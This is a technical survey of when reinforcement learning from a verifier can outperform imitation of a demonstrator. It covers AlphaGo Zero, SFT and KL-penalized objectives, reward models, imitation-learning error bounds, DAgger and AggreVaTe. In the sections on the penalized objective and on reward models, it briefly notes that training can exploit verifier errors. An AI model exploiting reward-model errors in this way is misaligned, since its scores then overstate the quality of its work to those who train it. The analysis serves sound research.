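# When reinforcement learning from a verifier can exceed imitation of the best available demonstrator

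## Demonstrators, verifiers and what it means to exceed a demonstrator

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce the behaviour of a demonstrator, which can be a person or another model (called a teacher). In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. A verifier can be anything that produces a score, from the rules of a game to a second model. Developers of language models use both methods, usually imitation first. Imitation trains the model towards the demonstrator's level of skill. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in target, so in principle the model can exceed the demonstrator. Whether it does in practice depends on the verifier, the model at the start of training, and the demonstrator's skill.

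A well-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves (DeepMind, 2017). In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of human games. On professional games, this human-trained network predicted the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training and 51.3% for a larger version after forty. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training.

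So the better predictor of human moves was the weaker player. This can happen because the move a professional would usually play is not always the best one. The self-play network was better at predicting who would win professional games (a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207), though the researchers had given that task little weight when they trained the other network to imitate human moves.

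AlphaGo Zero's training loop combined self-play with search. At each position the program simulated 1,600 lines of play and usually found stronger moves than the network alone would have picked. At the end of the game the rules determined the winner, for a reward of +1 or −1. The network then learned to match the moves that the search had favoured and to predict the winner, and the improved network made the next round of search stronger. The verifier was the rules of Go, which score every finished game correctly and also let the program simulate any line of play exactly. Few other tasks have such a reliable verifier and exact simulation, so the result is weak evidence about training with an imperfect verifier.

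### What each method optimizes

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The horizon, H, is the number of steps in an attempt. It was at most 722 moves in AlphaGo Zero's training games, and it is often thousands of tokens in a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns in an attempt. They judge a copy π̂ of a demonstrator π\* by the gap J(π\*) − J(π̂), which is zero for a perfect copy. They stress that π\* can be any policy, including one that is not optimal.

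For language models the usual form of imitation is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's adjustable parameters, x is a prompt, y is the demonstrator's response, and 𝒟 is the dataset of such pairs. p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that response, and 𝔼 denotes an average. The loss falls as the demonstrator's text becomes more probable. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the demonstrator's, including those for bad answers, because no term in the formula measures the quality of y. With limited data, the model copies the demonstrator imperfectly, and its early errors can lead it into situations the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes errors more often,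 a problem known as compounding error.

Reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward instead:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

The response y now comes from the model's own policy π_θ, and R(x, y) is the verifier's score. In the simplest case, R is an outcome reward, a single score for the whole attempt that is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The basic reinforcement learning update is similar to SFT, but it raises the log-probability of the model's own responses, weighted by R, rather than the demonstrator's. With a reward of 0 or 1, this amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own responses that reach the correct answer, so the model learns nothing if it produces none.

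Moving a student towards a better teacher does not always raise J, either. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that shifting the student's choice of next token towards the teacher's at a single step need not raise the student's expected reward if the student still writes everything after it. For example, a teacher might open a proof with a substitution that only the teacher can carry through. A student that copies this opening then does worse than it would with its own slower method.

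In practice developers often add a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, give the standard form:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

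The reward r again comes from the verifier, and π_ref is the starting model, usually produced by SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when they are identical. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this movement. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

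The gain from training depends heavily on the starting model. If the reward is 0 or 1 and β = 0.5, the probability of every correct response is multiplied by e², about 7.4, before rescaling. A model that starts out correct 10% of the time then ends at 45%, while one that starts at 0.1% ends at only 0.7%. The probability that the starting model gives to good responses is called its coverage, and when coverage is very low, even a perfect verifier helps little. Lowering β increases the gains, but it also lets training favor responses that the verifier wrongly scores highly, which researchers call overoptimization.

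Best-of-N gets some of the same improvement without training. The model draws N attempts, and the user keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines the value of best-of-N as the expected maximum of the N rewards. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.2 and the verifier never errs, the probability of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Best-of-N also stays near the starting model, with a KL divergence from it of at most log N − (N − 1)/N. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses this known bound to connect best-of-N with the penalized objective above. The bound rises from about 1.2 for N = 8 to about 3.2 for N = 64, so raising N works rather like lowering β.

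### Where the scores come from

For many tasks nobody can write down a rule that scores a response. People can still say which of two responses they prefer, and developers can fit a reward model to those choices. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

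The left side is the probability that a judge prefers response y_w to response y_l for the prompt x. The function r_φ is the reward model, a network with parameters φ that turns a prompt and a response into a number. The probability is 50% when the two scores are equal, 73% when y_w scores one point higher, and 88% when it scores two points higher. Training adjusts φ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)). The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the fit. The Elo ratings of Go players use the same kind of formula, with games in place of judgements.

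The analogy with Elo has limits. A chatbot ranking involves a few competitors that meet many times. In reward modelling the comparisons are extremely sparse, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, and the network has to predict scores for responses that nobody has compared. The paper also argues that getting the order of the scores right is enough to pick out the better response. That is sufficient for best-of-N, but not for the penalized objective, where the size of r relative to β determines how far the policy moves.

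A language model can also act as the judge, without a separate reward model. Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4 an instruction and two responses, and asked which response better matched the instruction. This is quick to set up, but the judge's preferences and oversights go straight into the training signal. A trained reward model has a related weakness. It is estimated from a finite set of choices, and a policy under training will tend to find the responses that the reward model overrates.

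Checking programs, by contrast, compare a final answer with a stored one, run code against tests, or apply the rules of a game. They rarely err within their scope, but that scope can be narrow. A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and a set of tests can miss a bug. All these verifiers are useful only to the extent that judging a response is easier than producing a good one, a difference called the generation-verification gap.

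### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Reinforcement learning beats imitation" can mean that the trained model beats a copy of the demonstrator, the demonstrator itself, or what imitation would have achieved with the same data or computation.

Suppose a teacher model solves 70 of 100 test problems, and a smaller student fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions solves 55. The student's developers then train it by reinforcement learning, using a program that checks answers, and it reaches 63. It now solves eight more problems than it did after imitation alone, but still seven fewer than its teacher. Suppose also that the money spent on reinforcement learning could have bought many more teacher solutions, and that fine-tuning on those would have brought the student to 65. Imitation would then have been the better use of the money, even though reinforcement learning improved the student.

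Real results can look similar. In *Residual Advantage* (2026), a student with 4 billion parameters learned mathematics from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Training on the teacher's signal alone brought the student to 79% of the teacher's average score, a gap of more than seven points. The best run, which combined the teacher's signal with a verifier, narrowed the gap to 5.4 points.

Even a model that only imitates the demonstrator can be hard to improve with reinforcement learning. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 tasks in which a model diagnoses a failed training run and a program grades the diagnosis. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, reinforcement learning added 0.22 points on tasks like those in training, with a confidence interval that includes zero (−0.06 to 0.51). On a held-out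 set of less familiar tasks, it added 0.33 points (0.02 to 0.68). Sagtani and Garg suggest that the gains were small because their algorithm learns from differences between several attempts at the same problem, and the errors left after SFT were mostly identical from one attempt to the next. The run lasted only 60 steps, so a longer one might have produced a larger gain.

AlphaGo Zero can be judged on the same three counts. Within a day it beat a network trained to imitate human players, but that network had learned from amateur games. The evidence that it surpassed the best humans is indirect but very strong. It won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and after longer training it won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0. The comparison at equal computation is the least clear. Silver and colleagues report that self-play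 needed only a few more hours of training than learning from human games, but that training included 4.9 million games of self-play with 1,600 simulations for every move, computation that imitation does not require.

### Why the demonstrator should be the best available

Outperforming a model trained by imitation means little if a better demonstrator was available to imitate. Sharma and colleagues found this problem in a recipe then common for open-source language models, which fine-tuned a model on responses from GPT-3.5 and then trained it further on the preferences of GPT-4, a stronger model. The further training often raised the model's win rate by more than ten percentage points, but fine-tuning the same starting models only on responses written by GPT-4 matched or beat the full recipe. Most of the apparent gain came from using a stronger model at the feedback stage.

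Sharma and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher yields more reward than training the student on accurate preferences between its own actions, because the student almost never tries an action as good as the teacher's usual ones. They note that the result would change if the student sometimes tried actions above the 80th percentile.

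Newer evidence points the other way in at least one setting. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compares reinforcement learning, using a 20-billion-parameter model as the verifier, with SFT on the outputs of a 120-billion-parameter model from the same family. Reinforcement learning scored 84.20 on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, and SFT scored 81.93. SFT also made the model worse at mathematics. Reinforcement learning therefore beat imitation of a much stronger demonstrator, which the older recipes did not achieve, but this is still not a win over the demonstrator itself.

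"Best available" also depends on how the demonstrator is used. A demonstrator that answers once is weaker than the same demonstrator with eight attempts and a checking program to pick the best. Developers who have a verifier for reinforcement learning could also use it to filter demonstrations, so a fair comparison should include imitation of the filtered demonstrations.

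## Theorems on how far a copied policy falls below its demonstrator

A copy of the best available demonstrator usually performs somewhat worse than the demonstrator. The size of this loss matters when comparing imitation with reinforcement learning, because a policy that learns from its own attempts can beat the copy just by recovering the loss. Depending on the theorem's assumptions, the estimated loss ranges from almost nothing to an amount that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

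### The quadratic bound

Supervised learning theory normally assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Imitation breaks this assumption because a policy's actions affect which situations it meets next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors therefore compound, leading to a loss bound that grows with the square of the horizon H.

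The argument is short. Suppose that each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, and that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given situation. Let e_t be the probability that the copy takes a different action at step t, measured on the situations that the demonstrator reaches at that step, and let e be the average of e_t over all H steps. Until its first mistake the copy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most e_t. That mistake can cost at most the rewards of the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all steps gives:

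$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t\,(H-t+1)\;\le\;H\sum_{t=1}^{H} e_t\;=\;H^2 e$$

The bound has two factors of H because the copy can make a mistake on any of the H steps, and each mistake can ruin up to H steps. If an attempt has 100 steps and the copy errs on one step in a thousand (H = 100, e = 0.001), the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 points. If the demonstrator earns 80 points, the copy could therefore earn only 70.

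Losses this large occur only in tasks where mistakes are permanent. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses a well-known example called CLIFF, in which a single wrong action takes the policy over an edge and it cannot get back. Suppose the policy earns 1 point for each step on safe ground and nothing after a fall. A copy that errs with probability 0.001 at every step then falls in about 9.5% of 100-step attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Each fall loses about 51 points on average, so the expected loss is 4.9 points, roughly half the bound.

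The copy loses the full 10 points only if it makes all its mistakes at the start. If it goes over the edge with probability 0.1 on the first step and never errs afterwards, its average error is still 0.001 per step, but one attempt in ten loses all 100 points. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quote a worst-case formula of this form in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They count costs rather than rewards, and the copy's cost is (1 − eH)J(π\*) + eH². This means the copy matches the demonstrator with probability 1 − eH and otherwise incurs the maximum cost at every step.

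An average error rate can therefore hide one decision that matters far more than the rest. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) gives an example with an imperfect demonstrator. The first action leads permanently either to a state that gives a reward of +1 per step or to one that gives −1. The demonstrator picks the good state 90% of the time and the copy 85%. There is no fixed horizon, but a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps.

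The demonstrator's value is then 79.2 and the copy's is 69.3, a gap of 9.9. The two policies differ in only one state, by 0.05, and that state has 1% of the weight, so their average difference is 0.0005. With this average, the maximum gap under Xu and colleagues' version of the quadratic bound is 2 × 100² × 0.0005 = 10, just above the gap in the example.

### DAgger and recoverability

Demonstrations contain few of the situations that the copy's own mistakes produce. Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) that collects labels for exactly those situations:

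1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recorded actions.
2. The learner's current policy performs the task, mistakes included. In some versions the demonstrator takes over at randomly chosen steps, mostly in the early rounds.
3. The demonstrator labels each situation that this policy reached with the action it would have taken there.
4. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the pooled set.
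5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the learner keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

For example, a careful driver's demonstrations may include no examples of a car half off the road. Once a policy trained on them drifts there, the driver can supply the steering that brings the car back.

How much this helps depends on recoverability, measured by μ, the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the demonstrator acts from then on. Ross and colleagues proved that a policy's shortfall is at most μHe, where e is now its average error on the situations it reaches itself.

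The proof uses a series of hybrid policies. In hybrid t, the copy acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator for the rest, so hybrid 0 is the demonstrator and hybrid H is the copy. Neighbouring hybrids differ only in who acts at one step. Switching from the demonstrator to the copy at that step loses nothing if they choose the same action, and at most μ otherwise. Summing the expected losses over all H steps gives a total of at most μHe.

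With μ = 2, the bound in the running example falls from 10 points to 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2 points. In the cliff example, a fall at the first step loses 100 points no matter who acts next, so μ = 100 and the bound is again 10 points.

The comparison between 10 and 0.2 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because an error rate of 0.001 is probably harder to reach on the copy's own situations, which are more varied than the demonstrator's. The full theorem for DAgger uses the error of the best single policy on the situations from all rounds, and the number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to μH. The demonstrator also has to remain available to label the situations from each round. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at a kart-racing game with a human demonstrator and at Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program that could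 easily supply labels.

A learner can also avoid quadratic growth by practising in the environment without further help from the demonstrator. In adversarial imitation, a second network learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and reinforcement learning trains the policy until the network can no longer do so. Swamy and colleagues sort imitation methods into three groups and give worst-case bounds for each:

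| What the learner compares with the demonstrator | Must the learner act in the environment? | Must the demonstrator answer queries? | Shortfall at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the demonstrator's situations (behaviour cloning) | No | No | eH² |
| Actions in the learner's own situations (DAgger) | Yes | Yes | μeH |
| Whole pattern of situations and actions (adversarial imitation) | Yes | No | eH |

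The e in each row measures a different kind of mismatch, so the bounds in the table can't be compared directly to rank the methods. Xu and colleagues, who proved a similar linear bound for adversarial imitation, give the same warning. The last row is still relevant to reinforcement learning in general, because practice alone can remove the quadratic term by training the policy on the situations it actually reaches.

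### How many demonstrations a good copy needs

The bounds so far take the error rate as given, but it depends on the number of demonstrations, which the developer chooses.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) covers tasks with a finite number of situations, |S|, without assuming that one situation is informative about another. With n demonstrations from a deterministic demonstrator, behaviour cloning has an expected error of about |S|/n per step. The quadratic bound then gives a shortfall of order |S|H²/n.

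They then proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even one that queries the demonstrator throughout n attempts, as DAgger does. In the hardest tasks, some situations are so rare that n attempts miss them. When one comes up later, the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess spoils the rest of the attempt. Querying doesn't help, because the learner can ask only about situations it has reached.

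Rajaraman and colleagues also narrowed the meaning of Ross and Bagnell's original example. The example contains a policy with error e that loses about H²e, but behaviour cloning would not produce that policy, because on this example it matches the demonstrator perfectly after a single demonstration. The example therefore shows only how much a bad copy can lose. The later lower bound was needed to show that on some tasks no learner can avoid a loss that grows as H². That bound does not hold if the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to each action. In that case, the worst-case shortfall for a deterministic demonstrator drops to order |S|H^{3/2}/n or better, which is smaller by a factor of 10 when H = 100.

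A neural network uses the same parameters at every step, so what it learns from one step can improve its choices at others. Foster and colleagues showed that this removes much of the penalty for long horizons. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, restate the result for a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is one of the B that the learner can represent. Cloning with the log loss, which is the supervised fine-tuning loss given earlier, then has a shortfall of order R log B/n, ignoring some logarithmic factors, where R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn. The horizon does not appear in the formula.

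Suppose every candidate policy is deterministic, and one departs from the demonstrator somewhere in an attempt with probability greater than p. The chance that it agrees with all n demonstrations is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). With B candidates, the chance that any such policy agrees with all the demonstrations is at most B exp(−pn). Setting this bound equal to a small failure probability δ gives p = log(B/δ)/n. Each demonstration tests a whole attempt, so the bound does not depend on the attempt's length. If log(B/δ) = 100, then 1,000 demonstrations limit the chance of any departure to 10%, whether attempts last 100 steps or 10,000.

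The horizon can still enter through R and B. Writing B₁ for the number of possible policies at a single step, the bound gives these rates:

| | Reward at every step (R = H) | One reward at the end (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One policy shared by all steps | H log B/n | log B/n |
| A separate policy for each step | H² log B₁/n | H log B₁/n |

The bottom-left rate has the same H² as the result of Rajaraman and colleagues, whose learner may need different actions for the same situation at different steps. The top-right rate fits a language model that solves mathematics problems for an outcome reward. This rate does not grow with the length of the solution, although harder problems may need a richer set of policies and so a larger B. Foster and colleagues also tested cloning on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where the horizon had little effect on the results.

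People and language models do not always act the same way in the same situation, which makes them harder to copy. For a total reward between 0 and 1, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a guaranteed upper limit on the shortfall of √(2 log(B/δ)/n). If log(B/δ) is again 100, this limit is 0.45 for 1,000 demonstrations and 0.1 for 20,000.

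These results leave less room for interaction with the demonstrator to help. Foster and colleagues proved that querying the demonstrator cannot beat log-loss cloning in general when the two are compared by the number of whole attempts the demonstrator labels. Li and Zhang instead count each labeled situation separately. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one situation at random from the attempt, asks the demonstrator for the right action there, and immediately updates the policy. After m labels, the policy's shortfall is of order μH log B/m.

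Suppose that one interactive label costs as much as C recorded steps of ordinary demonstration. The money for m labels then buys Cm/H full demonstrations, and cloning from those has a shortfall of order RH log B/(Cm). STAGGER has the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ. With R = 100 and μ = 2, interactive labels are worth buying if each costs well below 50 times as much as a recorded step. On the cliff, R/μ = 1, so STAGGER loses this advantage.

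In tests on four MuJoCo tasks with 1,000 steps per attempt, Li and Zhang found that STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than cloning to come close to the demonstrator's performance. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. Their demonstrators were trained networks, which can label any situation instantly. A person might find it much harder to judge an isolated moment from somebody else's attempt, which would raise C. STAGGER also runs a new attempt for every label, so it saves the demonstrator's time but uses more time in the environment.

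Li and Zhang's second algorithm combines the two sources of data. It first discards every policy that disagrees with the recorded demonstrations, then uses interactive labels to choose among the rest. Its guarantee is not much worse than that for either source alone, and in some of the MuJoCo tests it did better than training on either one.

### Continuous actions

The favourable results above suit tasks with a finite set of actions, such as tokens or board moves, where a good copy usually matches the demonstrator's action exactly. A robot's action is often a set of real numbers, which a copy almost always gets slightly wrong.

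Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions, compounding error can be exponential in the horizon H. This can happen even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the environment is exponentially stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast. In some such tasks, the error of any smooth, deterministic copy when deployed exceeds the best achievable error on the demonstrator's data by a factor exponential in H.

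Exponential growth differs from quadratic growth mainly on long tasks. If errors grew by 10% per step, they would multiply by about 14,000 over 100 steps, not far from 100² = 10,000. Over 200 steps, the factor would be about 190 million, compared with 200² = 40,000.

The proof uses two environments, each with its own demonstrator, and the learner has too little data to tell which pair it faces. Each demonstrator keeps its own environment stable but would destabilize the other. Both environments are stable without any control, so a learner could safely do nothing, but then it would not be imitating the demonstrator. A learner that does imitate the demonstrator destabilizes at least one of the environments, where small errors then grow exponentially.

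This lower bound covers any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the resulting policy is simple in the sense above. More complex policies can avoid it, such as those that use action chunking (choosing several actions at once and carrying them out without new observations) and diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing random noise. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the usual path also help, even with plain cloning. If the environment is unstable, however, exponential growth in error can be unavoidable for every method without further interaction.

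Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their hard tasks and found that plain cloning did poorly, diffusion policies did better, and chunking improved diffusion policies further. Random control signals, or no signals, eventually beat every learned policy because the system settled without control. They designed the task to be difficult, so these results don't show how often real robots face such conditions.

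Experiments with more typical robot tasks suggest that compounding error is sometimes a secondary problem. To investigate why action chunking helps, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trained diffusion policies that use only the two most recent observations, and varied the number of actions executed between observations from 1 to 15. Observing after every action worked best when the demonstrator acted on the current situation alone, but longer chunks helped when the demonstrator also relied on memory.

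On a furniture-assembly task, Zeng and colleagues also used a variant of DAgger to reduce compounding error directly. This changed the relation between chunk length and success much less than changing the type of demonstrator did. The direct comparison covers one simulated task, so it is weak evidence about robots in general. But it suggests that copies can also be poor because a policy with a short memory cannot reproduce a demonstrator with a longer one.

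### When the learner cannot represent the demonstrator

The theorem for log-loss cloning assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. This assumption fails for a robot with too short a memory, and probably for a small language model learning from a much larger one.

Rohatgi and colleagues analyse next-token prediction in this case. They measure mismatch by the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' distributions over whole attempts, which is zero if the distributions are identical. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most the square root of this number. In some tasks, even with unlimited data, next-token prediction settles on a policy at a squared distance of order ε²H from the demonstrator, although the best policy available to it is at a squared distance of at most ε².

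For example, if ε = 0.01 and attempts are 1,000 tokens long, the best available policy loses at most 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, the policy that training finds can be at a squared distance of 0.1, which allows a loss of up to 0.32. This problem remains even with unlimited demonstrations.

The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the problem. A known statistical method that compares distributions over whole attempts gets within a constant factor of the best available policy, but it takes too much computation to use in practice. Rohatgi and colleagues also devised a modified log loss that limits the penalty to roughly a factor of H, provided the learner can see the demonstrator's probabilities as well as its actions. No objective that adds up separate losses for each token can do substantially better, including those of interactive methods such as DAgger. Rohatgi and colleagues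 proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can bring the factor close to a constant for a simple family of models.

This barrier applies to imitation losses, not to training on a score for the whole attempt. Reinforcement learning may therefore have an advantage when a small student learns from a large teacher, because training can search for the best behaviour the student is capable of without spreading its limited capacity over every detail of the teacher's text.

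But *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that a learner that practices may have to explore every path through a task to find the one that earns a reward, even if it gets its reward from demonstrations, as in adversarial imitation. With 20 successive choices between two actions, there are about a million paths. Efficient methods reduce the search by starting the learner's attempts from situations that the demonstrator reached. A learner that starts two choices from the end has only four paths to try.

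### How far the results apply to text

Text generation fits the framework closely, and its environment only appends each chosen token to the text so far. Tokens are discrete, so the exponential lower bound for continuous actions does not apply. The learner also knows exactly how the environment responds, and Rajaraman and colleagues obtained a better rate using this knowledge. But that rate depends on the number of situations, and every possible beginning of a text counts as a separate situation, so the improvement has little practical value here.

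A language model normally cannot delete a token, but it can correct a mistake later in the text, so text is less like the cliff than it may seem. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, only 37% of 1,000-token answers would survive. Rohatgi and colleagues note that some researchers have suspected a fundamental limit of this kind in next-token prediction. But the calculation treats every error as fatal, whereas a model that writes a wrong sign can notice the error two lines later and redo the step. Many departures from the demonstrator are also not errors, since different wording can express the same argument.

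With an outcome reward, recoverability depends on how much a wrong token lowers the demonstrator's chance of success if it has to continue from there. Suppose a teacher solves a problem 90% of the time, and still solves it 85% of the time when it continues from a draft with a wrong sign. That error lowers its chance of success by 0.05. If the model has to state its answer first and a program grades only that answer, one wrong token can lower the chance by the full 0.9. A single value of μ for all text would have to cover the second case, so it would be far too large for the first. The quadratic and linear bounds are probably both too pessimistic for long solutions in which most errors are easy to repair.

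Even then, recoverability describes what the demonstrator could do after the mistake, while the copy has to continue by itself. Published solutions usually leave out false starts, so a model trained only on such solutions gets little practice in correcting errors. Developers can add demonstrations that contain corrections, or they can train the model on its own attempts. On-policy distillation, like DAgger, trains on the model's own attempts, using a teacher that grades every token. Reinforcement learning also trains on them, but uses a verifier's scores. Either approach should help most on tasks where the model makes many errors that it could have repaired.

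### Level with the demonstrator

All these theorems bound only how far the copy falls below its demonstrator. In the running example, where the demonstrator earns 80 points, they guarantee 70 points for cloning and 79.8 for DAgger with μ = 2. Better losses, more data and more queries can raise the guarantee to 80 but no higher. A copy may score above 80 if some of its mistakes are improvements, but training doesn't favour such mistakes, because both methods train the copy to match the demonstrator's action even where a better one exists.

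When reinforcement learning outperforms a cloned policy, the whole gain may come from repairing compounding errors. For example, if the demonstrator scores 80 points and reinforcement learning raises the clone from 70 to 78, DAgger might have achieved the same gain with labels and no reward. Matching the demonstrator could not explain a score above 80. To aim for such a score, a learner needs some information about which actions are better than the demonstrator's, which can come from a verifier or from estimates of how well the demonstrator would do after each possible action.

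## Surpassing demonstrators without a separate verifier

A learner can get information about which actions are better than the demonstrator's from sources other than a verifier. The demonstrator may be able to tell how well it would do after each possible action, including ones it would not take itself. Or the learner may have many demonstrators whose mistakes differ, so that the most common answer is right more often than any one demonstrator is.

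### The performance difference lemma

V(s) is the total reward that the demonstrator earns on average from situation s to the end of the attempt. Q(s, a) is the average total if the policy takes action a in situation s and the demonstrator acts from then on. Recoverability, μ, is the largest amount by which Q(s, a) can fall below V(s). Q(s, a) can also be higher than V(s), if a is better than what the demonstrator usually does in s.

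The performance difference lemma uses these values to give the exact gap between any policy π and the demonstrator π\*:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*)\;=\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\big[\,Q(s_t,\pi)-V(s_t)\,\big]$$

Here s_t is the situation that π itself reaches at step t, and Q(s_t, π) is the average of Q(s_t, a) over the actions that π might take there. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) credits the lemma to a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford.

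The proof uses the hybrid policies from the DAgger bound, where hybrid t follows π for the first t steps. Hybrids t − 1 and t therefore reach step t in the same situations. From there, hybrid t − 1 earns V(s_t) on average, and hybrid t earns Q(s_t, π). Adding up the differences between these two values over all H steps gives the gap between π and the demonstrator. The DAgger proof replaced each difference with its worst case, μ, so it could only limit losses. The lemma keeps the exact differences, some of which can be gains.

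If π chooses the action with the highest Q in every situation, every term in the sum is zero or positive, because V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the demonstrator's choices and an average is never higher than the maximum. This policy therefore cannot earn less than the demonstrator. It earns more if it ever reaches a situation where the demonstrator does not always choose an action with the highest Q.

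Suppose that in situation A the demonstrator picks evenly between two actions, one worth 5 points and the other worth 8. The demonstrator earns 6.5 on average, and the improved policy earns 8. A third action leads to situation B, where the demonstrator would earn only 2, although 10 is possible. Q is calculated as if the demonstrator acts from B onwards, so the third action has a value of 2 and the improved policy never takes it.

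The learner could repeat the procedure with the improved policy in the demonstrator's place, which is policy iteration, a standard form of reinforcement learning. If a single better action at B is enough to earn 10, the improved policy would already take that action whenever it reached B. The third action at A would then be worth 10, and the learner would choose it in the second round. But the learner would first have to measure how well its own policy does, because the demonstrator's values would be out of date.

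### AggreVaTe

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea and called it AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate. It collects data as follows:

1. The learner's current policy acts up to a randomly chosen step.
2. At that step the learner tries some action, for example a random one.
3. The demonstrator takes over and finishes the attempt, and the learner records the total reward from the tried action onwards.
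4. After many such attempts, the learner adds the records to those from earlier rounds and trains a new policy to choose the actions with the best results.

The demonstrator can also report its own estimate of the total instead of finishing the attempt. In that case, the learner needs no outside rewards. Otherwise, somebody still has to score the demonstrator's part of each attempt.

AggreVaTe and DAgger both train on situations that the learner's own policy reaches, but DAgger treats every disagreement with the demonstrator as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a car near a cliff. If the demonstrator just holds the wheel straight once the car has gone over the edge, it becomes very easy to imitate from then on, so DAgger could learn to drive off the cliff. AggreVaTe records the results of actions, and the recorded result of going over the edge is terrible.

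Cheng and Boots show that DAgger is a special case of AggreVaTe where the only cost is disagreement with the demonstrator. No policy can beat the demonstrator on that cost, because the demonstrator never disagrees with itself. With real rewards, and after enough rounds, the best policy that AggreVaTe produces earns at least J(π\*) − Hε, where J(π\*) is the demonstrator's expected total reward and H is the number of steps. The term ε is the average value per step that the best policy available to the learner loses relative to the demonstrator, and it can be negative. If the demonstrator earns 80 points over 100 steps and ε is −0.02, the guarantee is 82 points, whereas no bound for cloning or DAgger can exceed 80.

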